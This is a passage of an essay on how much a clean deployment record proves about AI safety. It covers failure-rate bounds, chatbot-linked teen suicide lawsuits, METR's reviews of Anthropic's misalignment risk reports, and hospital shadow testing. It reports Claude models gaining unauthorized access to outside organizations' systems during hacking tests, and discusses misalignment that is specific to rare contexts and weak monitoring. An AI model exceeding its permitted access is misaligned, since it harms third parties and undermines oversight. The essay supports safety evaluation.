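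A popular product can also make millions of decisions before its developer corrects it. Cursor retrains its coding model in about five hours. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or more than 500 million every five hours. If one in a million of ChatGPT's answers contributed to a serious injury, about 500 people would be hurt before a retraining cycle as fast as Cursor's could correct the fault.

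### What a clean record proves

Suppose a product fails at a rate p, and each use is independent of the others. Then

*chance of no failures in n uses = (1 − p)^n*

If p is high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising. We can therefore find an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, by setting the chance equal to 0.05. This gives p ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ n, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so

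*upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After ten million uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10 million, which would mean about 300 failures in the next billion uses. Those failures would hardly matter in a music quiz, but they could cause 300 deaths if the questions were about sedatives.

Popular products can easily supply enough uses to test whether failures are rare. To show that a system fails less than once in a million operations, the target that McDermid and colleagues mention for traditional safety engineering, a developer needs about three million uses without a failure. A product that handles 2.5 billion messages a day reaches that number in less than two minutes. It is much harder to make sure that someone notices the failures and that later uses resemble the earlier ones.

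If monitoring detects only a share d of the failures, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). When d is 10%, ten million uses with no detected failures put the limit at 3,000 failures per billion uses, instead of 300. Users miss many failures because they can't judge the answers. It took test cases written by doctors, for example, to reveal that ChatGPT Health often underestimated emergencies.

Developers can miss failures too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, because the first search had missed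 some transcripts. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed the first three only after problems at OpenAI prompted it to look back, so until then its record looked better than it was.

Even with perfect monitoring, n should count only uses that resemble the new one. If 2,000 of ten million clean conversations were about combining medicines, the upper limit on the failure rate for that subject is 3 ÷ 2,000, or about one in 670. If none were about identifying military targets, the record provides no limit for that use. Attackers also deliberately break the assumption that new requests resemble past ones, because they search for the rare request that causes a failure and then repeat it.

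A new version of a model presents a similar problem, because the existing record is of the old version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes addressing this by replaying past conversations. The new model receives the start of a real, anonymized conversation and writes the next reply, which the company can check for faults. The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, this method correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the time.

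Replaying recorded consumer chats through a new model is one of the best uses of a large record, because it shows how the model would handle requests that people really make. But ruling out a fault that occurs more than once in a million chats would take about three million replays without that fault. Consumer chats also contain few of the requests that a surgeon or an air-traffic controller would make.

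### Small risks to many people

Christiano acknowledged that a situation can get worse in many small steps even when every decision is low-stakes. Several families say something like this happened in their children's conversations with chatbots.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the characters drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the product lacked proper safeguards for a child who talked about suicide. Character.AI said it took safety seriously, and argued in court that the right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

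Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. The settlement did not resolve whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had become his closest confidant, discussed suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it, and that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards. Families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California that month, four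 of them over suicides.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A test with one question and one answer can't reveal that fault, so this is another example of learning from real use. But if the family's account is right, the fault led to a death, in a product that many people used for homework.

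OpenAI has also estimated how many of its users are in crisis. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so

*800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week*

The second group would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, and it may have helped many of these people. But if 1% of the 1.2 million received an answer that made things worse, that would be 12,000 people a week.

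OpenAI said at the same time that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. The same month, California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Society adapted, as supporters of gradual release expect, but this happened 20 months after Sewell Setzer died.

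### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. In March 2026, METR agreed that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It said it would have been less confident if the public had not used the model for weeks without a major incident.

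That is a reasonable use of a deployment record, since many users would probably have noticed a model that misbehaved often. But an early version of the same model had already gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January, and nobody had found out yet. This happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that the absence of known incidents can be weak evidence that none have occurred.

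Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers more capable models and argues, partly from experience with earlier ones, that severe "pervasive" misalignment is unlikely. Pervasive misalignment would appear in many kinds of situations, so ordinary use is a good way to look for it. Anthropic treats "context-dependent" misalignment separately because it might appear only in conditions too rare for testers to encounter. Mowshowitz suggests that one such condition could be a chance for the model to gain a lot by misbehaving. A request for a recipe rarely gives a model that chance, but running a company's important systems might.

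In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

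The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

If a model has a clean record because it isn't yet able to do serious harm, the record becomes less reassuring as the model improves. OpenAI's earlier models stayed within their restrictions partly because they gave up easily, so the company could learn little from them about how a more persistent model would behave. Anthropic's report itself lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

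### Evidence for a more serious use

A hospital that wants a popular assistant to judge how urgently patients need care should test it on that task. The hospital first has to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures it can accept. It can then run the assistant in "shadow mode", where staff treat patients as usual without seeing the assistant's advice, and later compare the advice with what was wrong with each patient.

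To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, the hospital has to test it on about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. If one patient in 50 has an emergency, that takes about 150,000 patients. If the assistant misses one, the test needs about 4,700 emergencies, or nearly 240,000 patients. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if their patients and procedures were similar enough.

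The hospital also has to measure how well it detects failures. It could plant 200 errors among the assistant's answers and count how many its reviewers find. If they find 150, d is 75%, and the test needs a third more cases. When staff start to act on the advice, the hospital should keep planting errors, in case reviewers become less careful.

For some decisions, nobody can collect thousands of comparable cases. Wars differ from one another, and enemies change their behaviour once they know how a system works. In these cases, developers need other evidence, such as the results of determined attempts to make the system fail and proof that separate safeguards still work when the model fails.

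It also helps to make decisions reversible. If an agent can only move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, an engineer can undo a bad deletion. If a pharmacist independently checks every prescription that a model drafts, an error can be corrected before the patient takes the drug. Such measures reduce ρ, the most harm that one decision can do, and bring some serious work closer to Christiano's low-stakes setting, but they can't undo a missile strike.

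OpenAI's current policy, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It also introduces safety cases. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities add complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The reviews cover a model up to its release, but a customer who later gives it a more dangerous job may not trigger another review.

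Outsiders also need to see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra wants independent investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it. A company that cites its record of consumer use could start by publishing how many past uses resembled the new one, how it searched for failures, and what share of planted failures it found.
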